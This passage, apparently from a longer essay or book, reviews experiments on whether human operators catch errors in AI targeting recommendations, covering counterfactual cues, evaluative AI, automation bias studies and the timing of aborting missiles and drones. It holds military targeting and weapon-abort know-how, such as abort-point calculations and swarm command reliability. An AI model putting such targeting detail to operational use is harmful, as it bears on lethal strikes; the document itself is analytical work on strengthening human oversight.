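The value of waiting can be calculated. Suppose the 0.86 is a well-calibrated probability, and a side view would identify launchers and other trucks correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the first picture. The side view then has a 79% chance of indicating a launcher, which would raise the probability to 98%, and a 21% chance of indicating something else, which would lower it to 41%. A commander can weigh that roughly one in five chance of finding the target doubtful against the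 risk that the launcher fires or drives away during the 40-second wait.

### Why a test may help more than a reason

A conventional explanation lists the features that support the software's answer, such as a tube, heavy wheels and a position under trees. An operator can confirm all of these and still be looking at a works truck. The counterfactual cue points the operator to the feature most worth doubting. It also specifies in advance what finding would justify a refusal, which may make it easier for a junior operator to disagree with the machine and defend the decision to a superior.

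*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists that gives some support to this idea. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller nevertheless has doubts about counterfactual explanations, because they tell the user why another answer is not the best one but not why it might be right. An operator could read "without the tube, 0.40" as proof that the tube is conclusive. The wording probably matters a lot, and "check the tube: the score falls to 0.40 without it" at least prompts the operator to check.

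### Evidence for and against the operator's own idea

Miller, a computer scientist, proposes that in some situations the machine should stop recommending answers. Instead, the user chooses a hypothesis and the software supplies the evidence for and against it, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. In Miller's example, software for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions down to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen might list the lesion's colour and bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. The doctor can then do the same for the other two conditions.

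With the truck, the operator could pick "works truck carrying pipes" and see the evidence for and against it, then do the same for "launcher". *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that generates this kind of evidence from images, with skin cancer as the example.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence:

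*weight = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)*

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a truck has a tube on its roof, as do 60% of launchers and 5% of other trucks. The ratio is 12, and its natural logarithm gives a weight of about 2.5. The truck is also travelling without an escort, as do 20% of launchers and 80% of other trucks, which gives a ratio of 0.25 and a weight of about −1.4. If the two cues are independent, as the method assumes, together they favour "launcher" by 3 to 1. The probability of a launcher is then 75% if launchers and other trucks are equally common, but only about 6% if launchers make up 2% of the trucks in the area. A screen that shows only the balance of evidence would therefore mislead an operator where launchers are rare.

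Miller limits the proposal to important, infrequent decisions made by someone with time to explore the options. A planner with an hour to consider one building meets these conditions, but a reviewer with 40 recommendations an hour or a crew under missile attack does not. Miller also expects the approach to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), a position paper by Yin, Miller and colleagues that reports no experiment, proposes using formal models of argument so that several systems with different sources can debate a hypothesis.

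### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach keeps the recommendation but delays it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, known as cognitive forcing, in a 2021 experiment. Le and colleagues describe them:

- on demand, where people see the recommendation only if they ask for it;
- update, where people decide first, then see the recommendation and may change their answer;
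- wait, where the recommendation appears after 30 seconds.

According to Miller's summary, these designs slightly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but did not significantly change their overall performance. Participants liked them least, even though they reduced that reliance more effectively. This is a reason not to choose a targeting display by asking operators which one they prefer.

People who decide before seeing the machine's assessment may not check that assessment independently afterwards. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in the workshop paper *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people who commit to an answer may become anchored to it, and still have to work backwards from the machine's output to understand that output. They accept that high automation may be better when time is critical.

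A 30-second delay would also be too long for many attacks. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, it would have taken up the operator's entire veto period. The update design has no fixed delay, so it seems more practical for targeting, at least under control by consent. An operator could record "launcher", "other" or "can't tell" before the software's label appears.

### What happened when people used these cues

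Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, ran the experiment most directly relevant to wrong advice. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and rated the movement, then saw the software's rating and could change their own. One version of the software showed the three measurements that mattered most to its rating. The other also showed counterfactuals, such as how much smaller the shoulder and elbow movements would have to be for the rating to drop from full to limited movement. Each person judged eight cases with each version, and the software was wrong in five of the eight.

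Lee and Chew's headline result is that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong advice by 21%. By their counts, people shown counterfactuals accepted wrong advice 39 fewer times out of 85, but also rejected right advice 10 more times out of 51. The 21% is the net gain of 29 correct decisions out of 136. People's ability to tell wrong advice from right rose by about 26 percentage points.

When software is wrong in most cases, people make better decisions if they become more suspicious of it. If their behaviour changed in the same way with software that was right 90% of the time, they would accept about 5 fewer wrong recommendations in every 100 cases and reject about 18 more right ones. That trade-off might be good when a mistaken strike would kill a family and a missed truck will come past again, but it would be bad for a crew defending a city against missiles.

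Counterfactuals reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. On an accuracy scale of 0 to 100, wrong advice lowered therapists' scores by 8.6 points without counterfactuals and by 2.8 with them. Laypeople's scores fell by 18 points without them and 14 with them. Participants found the counterfactual version less useful and said it took more effort. They also trusted it less, rating their trust at 45 out of 100 on average, compared with 74 for the other version. The lower trust was a better match for the software's performance, since it was right in only 37.5% of cases.

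An experiment has to distinguish people who have become better at spotting errors from people who have become more suspicious of everything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measures how well people tell the cases apart (their sensitivity) separately from how readily they answer yes in general. Its 290 participants looked for themes in texts under five designs, ranging from no AI help to evidence without a recommendation.

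Le and colleagues tested evidence for competing hypotheses on 302 members of the public, who classified 12 houses as low, medium or high in price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the answer it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against each price level, with no recommendation.

| What people saw | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Chose a different answer when the model was right | Discrimination |
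|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 8 points |
| Evidence only, answer hidden | 54% | 41% | 5 points |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% | 22 points |

Hiding the model's answer made people disagree with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so it barely affected their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Seeing the evidence for every option improved that ability considerably and took no longer. All three groups needed about 18 minutes for the whole task. People in the best group still agreed with more than half of the model's mistakes. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and every participant in that group chose it, but the right answer was "high".

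A later test found no such benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The group that could click to see evidence for and against did not make significantly better estimates and engaged with the evidence only superficially. The two studies used different tasks and different displays. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, while Kornowicz showed none until people asked for it. Students in the earlier vehicle experiments also often failed to ask for details, so a targeting display should probably not hide its most important cue behind a button.

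The form of a counterfactual may also matter. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals that gave a range significantly improved people's estimates, but those that gave a single value for each feature did not. For the truck, a single-value counterfactual would be "not a launcher if the tube were 2 metres long", and one with a range would be "not a launcher with any tube under 2 metres".

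People who saw ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide, but this effect disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten facts about each house. Operators often have incomplete information too. Relying on the AI more was sensible in this task because it was usually more accurate than the participants, but the result doesn't show that ranges help people catch mistakes.

*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), an earlier paper by Le, Miller and colleagues, tested explanations of what would change a model's confidence rather than its answer. In two studies, these explanations improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it. The paper left the effect on decisions to future work, so its results don't show that the explanations help people make better decisions.

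### When transparency makes people less careful

An explanation can make software seem more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants saw answers from an AI that the experimenters had set to be right half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features had influenced each answer.

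People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with either attitude were more likely to abandon a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Once the analysis accounted for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such mistakes, but the harmful effect through the attitudes was larger (0.43 against −0.26 on the paper's scale). Overall, people who saw the AI as more transparent followed more of its advice, both wrong and right.

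This evidence against explanations is weaker than it may appear. The experimenters assigned the explanations at random, but they could not assign how transparent each person found the AI, and trusting people may rate software as clearer. The correlation between receiving an explanation and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The explanations were also lists of influential features, not counterfactuals. The shift in responsibility is still a plausible danger in a targeting cell, where an officer might feel that a well-explained recommendation needs no further defence. Matschak and colleagues suggest having users record their own judgement first and justify any later switch to the AI's answer.

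*Adjust for Trust* (2025) explores a different safeguard. When the user's trust is high, the system shows reasons why the AI might be wrong. The paper cites three earlier papers in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations. In a targeting system, trust would probably be high after a long run of correct recommendations.

None of these experiments involved choosing targets. Lee and Chew's seven therapists were the only participants clearly judging cases from their own profession, and most of the others were recruited online to guess prices or incomes for small payments. An Israeli experiment provides closer military evidence. In it, more detail closed the gap between human and machine sources, but the experiment did not test counterfactual cues. Officers may check more carefully than online participants because lives depend on it, or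 less carefully because they are tired and hurried.

### How a counterfactual cue can mislead

Several equally small changes might each bring the launcher score below 0.5, such as removing the tube, removing one axle, or changing the type of road. A display that mentions only the tube leaves the operator unaware of the others. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several varied counterfactuals, though each one takes time to read. They also warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual does not prove it was irrelevant. The classifier may be relying on the road even if the cue never mentions it.

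A cue may suggest a change that is impossible. When Wachter and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model that predicted law students' grades, the software proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. Restricting each feature to values it can actually take solved that problem. Images are harder, because changing many pixels by amounts too small for a person to see can change a classifier's answer. Such a change is mathematically a counterfactual, but it gives the operator nothing to look for. Designers can avoid this by allowing only changes to recognisable parts, such as a tube or a wheel.

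Even a realistic cue describes the classifier, not the target. Wachter and colleagues point out that such statements reveal what a belief depends on, and the belief can be false. If someone trusts a stranger only because the stranger is a Capricorn, then "if he were not a Capricorn, I would not trust him" is an accurate counterfactual. Similarly, the cue may be right that the tube produces the launcher score even though the vehicle is a works truck. An enemy who puts fake tubes on ordinary trucks would produce the same cue. Checking the tube helps only if the operator can tell a real one from a fake.

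Reading the cue also takes some of the time available for the decision. Lee and Chew's participants took 18 seconds longer per decision with counterfactuals (75 seconds) than without them (57 seconds). In the earlier example of 40 recommendations an hour, adding 18 seconds to each 63-second check would raise the average wait to about six minutes, and adding a mandatory 30-second pause would make the queue grow without limit. A cue of two words and an outline around the tube would presumably take less time to read than the paragraphs of text in the stroke experiment, but examining the tube would also take time.

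## How often operators catch the machine's mistakes

Displays and cues are worth the time they take only if operators then reject more of the machine's wrong recommendations without rejecting right ones just as readily. The measure of this is discrimination, the gap between the two rejection rates. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each check the whole list:

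| Reviewer | Rejects, of the wrong ones | Rejects, of the right ones | Wrong ones approved | Right ones lost | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 0 points |
| B | 60% | 10% | 40 | 90 | 50 points |
| C | 30% | 30% | 70 | 270 | 0 points |

Reviewer C rejects the most recommendations, 300 to B's 150, but catches half as many mistakes. One in ten of the machine's recommendations was wrong, and one in ten of those C approves is still wrong, so C does no better than deleting 30% of the list at random. Reviewer A's rejections are also no better than random, but A makes fewer of them.

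A discrimination score doesn't show how strict a reviewer should be. Someone who rejects 90% of the wrong recommendations and 40% of the right ones also scores 50 points, but approves only 10 wrong recommendations and rejects 360 right ones. Whether that is better than B depends on how much harm a mistaken strike or a missed target would do. For comparison, the students in the 2024 vehicle experiment scored about 60 points.

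To calculate the figure, researchers have to mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count the rejections of each separately. Reports of experiments on military tasks have rarely included both counts in a usable form, so some of their main results are weaker evidence of how often operators catch mistakes than they seem.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the last five rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

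After answering, most participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to relying on it appropriately. People who got every practice aircraft wrong also changed their answer after AI advice more often than those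 who got every one right (more than 25% of the time, compared with 18%).

But a changed answer can be a correction or a new mistake. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many people had good reason to want help. They could not know that this advice was no better than chance. The peak of 25% therefore measures how willing people were to be persuaded. It is evidence of automation bias only if most of the changed answers were new mistakes.

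An analysis in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring discrimination by calculating what share of people's changed answers were corrections. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, and only when the advice came from the AI.

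| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, by the paper's count | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is about twice the second because the two percentages are taken over different sets of rounds. The 3.9% is 20 cases out of all 516 rounds, but only about half of those rounds had wrong advice, so the rate within that half is roughly double. The figures of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to how often people gave way when the machine was wrong, which was about one time in twelve for cadets and nearly one in five for civilians.

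The 44.4% figure has a more serious problem. If the AI's advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, then 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down 89% of the right advice. That is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. More likely, the count includes every round in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The evidence is therefore weak for their finding that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

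The same counting rule would hide another kind of failure, because a cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected wrong advice. The published totals therefore can't be used to work out how well cadets told wrong advice from right. A crude calculation gives a difference of about 3 percentage points, with cadets rejecting 92% of wrong advice and 89% of right advice, but most of those rejections were probably cases where the cadet and the AI agreed.

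The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think military education and classes on AI may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, who got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores. The civilians had also answered in 2022, before most people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but willingness to doubt an AI might well depend on it.

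Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made little difference to civilians. Giving more weight to a well-tested system would be a good habit in service, but it could not help anyone catch mistakes in the experiment, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

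The experiment tested only one of the two forms of automation bias. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not measure how often people miss a problem because the machine gives no alert. Such misses are a serious danger in targeting, for instance when a family climbs into a truck and the software does not warn the operator.

### When officers trust people more than software

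Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they ran two experiments using a replica of the interface and functions of a real targeting decision-support system. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the design, in which participants judge intelligence that either an AI or human analysts supply about a target.

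*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in the study were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations, and criticises legal scholars for often assuming automation bias in targeting without evidence.

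Officers approved fewer strikes recommended by software than by human analysts, which suggests they were not deferring to software simply because it was software. But comparing approval rates cannot show whether they caught mistakes. Suppose officers approve 80% of recommendations from analysts and 70% of those from software, one in ten from each source is wrong, and officers cannot tell the wrong ones from the right ones. For every 1,000 recommendations from each source, they would approve 80 mistakes from the analysts and 70 from the software. They would also reject 90 more correct recommendations from the software than from the analysts.

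An officer could show algorithm aversion in this comparison while exercising only nominal control, for example by approving 95% of the analysts' targets and 90% of the software's without examining any of them. The comparison treats the analysts' intelligence as the standard, but officers may accept that too readily as well.

The effect of the extra detail is equally hard to interpret. According to the abstract, it led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations as well as less aversion. Officers may have approved more strikes because they could see which recommendations were sound, or because the detail made all of them more persuasive. Earlier experiments with explanations produced both effects. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to include recommendations they knew were wrong and measure the approval rate for those separately.

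Press reports from Gaza describe very quick approvals, so one of the blog's readers wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. That is possible, but the experiment's results and the press reports could also both be accurate, because a person considering one strike in an experiment has no queue of targets and no commander waiting for the next one.

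### Labels that people ignored

An Australian experiment did separate cases where the machine's output was right from cases where it was wrong. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 81 trainee officers to play the gunner of a remotely operated weapon, who was protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each video clip of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached or walked past. The trainees fired by clicking a mouse, and had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

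The stranger held a rifle or a camera in one series of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and the researchers made some labels right and others wrong. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on them. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees.

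| Label on the clip | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the blurred clips, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, which is surely chance.

Many trainees shot people who were holding a camera. When the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the researchers' model estimates that 94% of decisions in clear footage were correct if the stranger held a rifle, but only 32% if the stranger held the camera, which had an unusual shape. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but they made no measurable difference in the clear footage. Trainees were very confident whether their decisions were right or wrong, and more confident with the blurred footage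 than with the clear.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the same experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They argue that those who expect AI to make soldiers more humane and those who expect it to make them careless both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. The trainees in the experiment mostly relied on their own eyes. One possible reason is that the researchers had told them the labels might be wrong.

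Ignoring the labels was also sensible, because half the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, so a label gave no information about what the stranger was holding. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The researchers suggest that future experiments use software that is right 80% of the time, to test whether people can benefit from correct labels and still reject wrong ones.

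The experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. The 27 trainees in the blurred round made 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label. With so few decisions, the difference between two percentages in the table has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. A real effect of 5 or 10 points would matter a great deal in a system that makes thousands of recommendations.

### Advice that people obeyed

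Colin Holbrook and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published in 2024. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of photographs, each marked with a symbol as enemy or ally. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

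Giving in to random objections makes someone who is usually right less accurate, because they change more right answers than wrong ones. If a person is right 70% of the time, a robot objects to half of their answers at random, and the person gives way to 60% of the objections regardless of who is right, their accuracy drops to 58%.

The machine's advice was equally useless in the Australian experiment, the aircraft task and the drone mission, because it was either right about half the time or purely random. The three studies differed in how well people could check that advice.

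| Participants | How they could check the advice | Response to worthless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Australian trainees | Watching the person on video | No detectable effect |
| West Point cadets | Comparing a partly hidden aircraft with known features | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Young civilians | The same, with less skill | Followed about 18% of wrong advice |
| Participants in the drone mission | Recalling a photograph they had glimpsed | Gave way in most disagreements |

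The rows are not strictly comparable. The drone figure covers only disagreements, while the two aircraft figures probably include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. The experiments also differed in many other ways. For example, one used a robot that talked to people, and another used a small text label. Still, the order of the rows is what one would expect if people rely on the machine when they lack evidence of their own.

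*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, a 2017 review of the wider research, supports this. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera examined 40 studies of people who made errors while using automation, and rated how hard it was to verify the machine's output in each task. They found automation bias even in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis in which the output was hard to verify. Most specialists had believed the bias occurs only when people do several things at once. Lyell and Coiera suspected that mental load causes the bias in both cases, since a complicated check can take as much attention as a second task.

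Identifying a target is much more like making a diagnosis than spotting a rifle on a clear video. To check a claim that a building is a command post, an operator may have to compare intercepted calls, old reports and the movements of people who have never been on camera. The Australian result is therefore most relevant to a gunner who can see the target, and the drone experiment to a reviewer who has little more than the machine's assessment.

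### Why a better machine can have worse checkers

People supervising a reliable machine become less watchful, a problem known as the automation conundrum. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a targeting task. Eighteen people matched targets with units that could attack them, using software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some versions only organised the information, while others recommended decisions. Reliable software made people faster. At 80% reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy more when the software recommended decisions than when it only organised information.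 At 60%, wrong output reduced accuracy with both kinds of software. Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data.

Part of the problem is that as software makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of a reviewer's rejections are unjustified. Reviewer B rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, B rejects 150, and 60 of those rejections are justified. If better software cuts the wrong ones to 10, B rejects 105, and only 6 of those rejections are justified. Anyone who saw those results would tell B to be less suspicious, and B would probably agree. That advice might even be right for the average recommendation, but B would then catch fewer than six of the ten remaining mistakes, and any that B missed could still kill a family.

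Operators who see a machine make mistakes trust it less. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical forecast and a human one. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake, and they avoided the algorithm even when they had seen it do better. The Australian trainees who gave up on the labels after one error reacted similarly.

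An operator's trust may therefore depend on which errors come to light. A camera may show at once that the software mistook a tractor for a tank, while nobody returns to a destroyed building to find out who was inside. An operator who sees only the harmless errors could learn to distrust the software on vehicles and trust it on buildings, where its mistakes go undiscovered.

Most of these experiments probably overstate how well people would catch rare errors. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, so even a short session gave participants several chances to notice something odd. A system in actual use may be wrong once in 20 or once in 100 recommendations, so an operator could finish a shift without seeing an obvious mistake.

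### What a countdown does to experts

The participants in these experiments were trainees, students or members of the public, apart from the Israeli personnel. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a version of their own job. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

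The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), experts replaced a right answer with a wrong one that matched the AI's mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. In another 29 cases, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

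Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent. There were 19 among the 280 estimates made with a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. But in those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Experts also moved closer to the AI's figure when they were in a hurry, whether or not the figure was accurate.

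The researchers acknowledge that two groups of 19 are too small to rule out a modest rise in frequency. The 7% has the same weakness as the cadets' 3.9%, because the total it is calculated from includes all the images the AI got right. Some of the changes might also have happened without the AI, since pathologists often disagree about such estimates and the same person may give a different answer two weeks later. A control group that did the task twice without help would have shown how often such changes happen anyway.

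The AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A targeting system could likewise improve an army's decisions on average while causing some mistakes that its operators would not have made alone, and the better average would not help the people harmed by those mistakes.

The result does not apply directly to the last step of an attack, because a choice between approving and refusing cannot be slightly wrong. It is more relevant to the estimates behind that choice, such as how many civilians are in a building. If the software estimates 5 and an officer knows that is too low, a hurried officer may correct it to 10 when an unhurried one would have reached 20. Both would believe they had used their own judgement.

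Experience gave the pathologists some protection, since those with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's estimate. But experts felt surer of their answers with the AI than without it, and those who felt surest with it relied on it most. This finding, like the Australian trainees' confidence in their mistakes, is a reason not to accept an operator's certainty as proof of a careful check.

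Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Hurried people may rely on its advice more because they have no time to check it, or, in some tasks, less because they have no time to read it. The countdown was also artificial. In hospitals and targeting cells, time pressure usually comes from the number of cases still waiting.

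### Stakes, workload and long shifts

High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to act on a machine's advice, but they may not make people better at checking it. The Israeli participants were most averse to the software when many civilians might die, but nobody knows whether they refused the right strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than by action. An officer who worries about blame therefore has a reason to refuse doubtful strikes and some good ones too.

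Responsibility can also make operators less willing to overrule a machine. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people use a machine's recommendation to protect themselves from guilt. An officer who follows the software and kills civilians can put some of the blame on it, while one who overrules it and lets an enemy escape carries the blame alone.

It can also be hard to say afterwards which error a crew made. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes shoot-down as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. Puscas blames overconfidence in the same system. Neither explanation fits very well, since the captain probably never saw the right data.

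Workload in these experiments was mostly light. The pathologists, cadets and trainees each had one case at a time and nothing else to do. Some of the Australian trainees complained that 20 seconds was too long and gave them no sense of urgency, and the researchers suspect that people in a hurry would have used the labels more. Rovira's experiment included a second task, but it had only 18 participants.

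The sessions were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that their trainees had no time to get tired, whereas a real watch can last for hours. An operator who receives 40 recommendations an hour has seen 200 after five hours, perhaps all of them correct. No experiment described here measured how likely that operator is to catch the next mistake.

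## Stopping or redirecting an attack

An operator who catches a mistake must enter a stop command and, on some consoles, confirm it. The console sends the command to the weapon, which checks and accepts it, then turns away, goes back to circling or destroys itself. If any of these steps fails, the attack goes ahead.

### From the operator's hand to the weapon

Suppose the family climbs into the requisitioned truck, in the operator's view, when the missile has 10 seconds of flight left. Pressing the button takes 1 second, confirming takes 2, transmission takes 1, and the missile needs 3 seconds to turn away. That leaves the operator 3 seconds to notice, understand and decide, or 5 if no confirmation is required.

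Requiring operators to confirm a stop is meant to prevent accidental stops, so its value depends on how common those are and how much harm they do. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks, operators without a confirmation step accidentally stop 5 that should go ahead. With confirmation, they stop none by accident, but 2 necessary stops come too late. If the targets are trucks, 5 lost opportunities are probably better than 2 mistaken strikes. But if the weapons are interceptors defending a city, an accidental stop can lead to as many deaths as a mistaken launch.

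A better design lets the operator break off the attack with one press and then choose whether to abandon or resume it. This works only for weapons that can resume an attack. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator break off an attack and commit the munition again later.

The weapon must also verify that a stop command comes from its own side, since an enemy who could forge one could disarm it. This check can block a real command. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the codes for one of its identification methods, and a similar omission could cause a weapon to reject its operator's command. If the weapon confirms that it received the command, the operator knows whether to try again, although the transmission may reveal the weapon's position.

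A weapon diverted from its target still has to come down somewhere. Planners need to choose a safe place before launch, because an operator with three seconds left will not have time to find one on a map.

### Where the last abort point lies

For a guided missile, the last abort point depends on how quickly it can get clear of the target. If it accelerates sideways at a steady rate, then:

*time needed = √(2 × distance to clear / sideways acceleration)*

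A hypothetical missile that has to miss its target by 200 metres and can accelerate sideways at 50 metres per second squared needs 2.8 seconds to move that far. At 250 metres per second, it flies about 700 metres in that time. If the operator's signal takes another second to reach the missile, the operator has to press the button at least 3.8 seconds before impact. A missile with a larger warhead has to miss by more, so the operator has to send the command earlier.

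Many missiles cannot be stopped or redirected in flight. The American Javelin anti-tank missile takes no commands after launch, so the last chance to stop it is before the soldier fires. Newer versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile have a two-way satellite link, and controllers can redirect one to a different target during a flight that may last more than an hour. Patriot crews apparently had some ability to stop an interceptor, since an Army board wanted to reprimand the director in the second shoot-down for not ending the engagement after launch. But an interceptor's flight is short, and the director first had to realise that something was wrong.

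A loitering munition gives the operator more time while it circles. Waiting does little harm until the battery or fuel runs low. Once the munition dives, the operator has only seconds, much as with a missile. The best time for a last look at the target is therefore when deciding whether to start the dive.

Each drone in a swarm has its own last abort point, and some drones may miss the abort command. If each of ten drones has a 95% chance of receiving it, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Sending the command three times would raise this to 99.9% if the failures were independent, but a jammer or a hill may block all three attempts.

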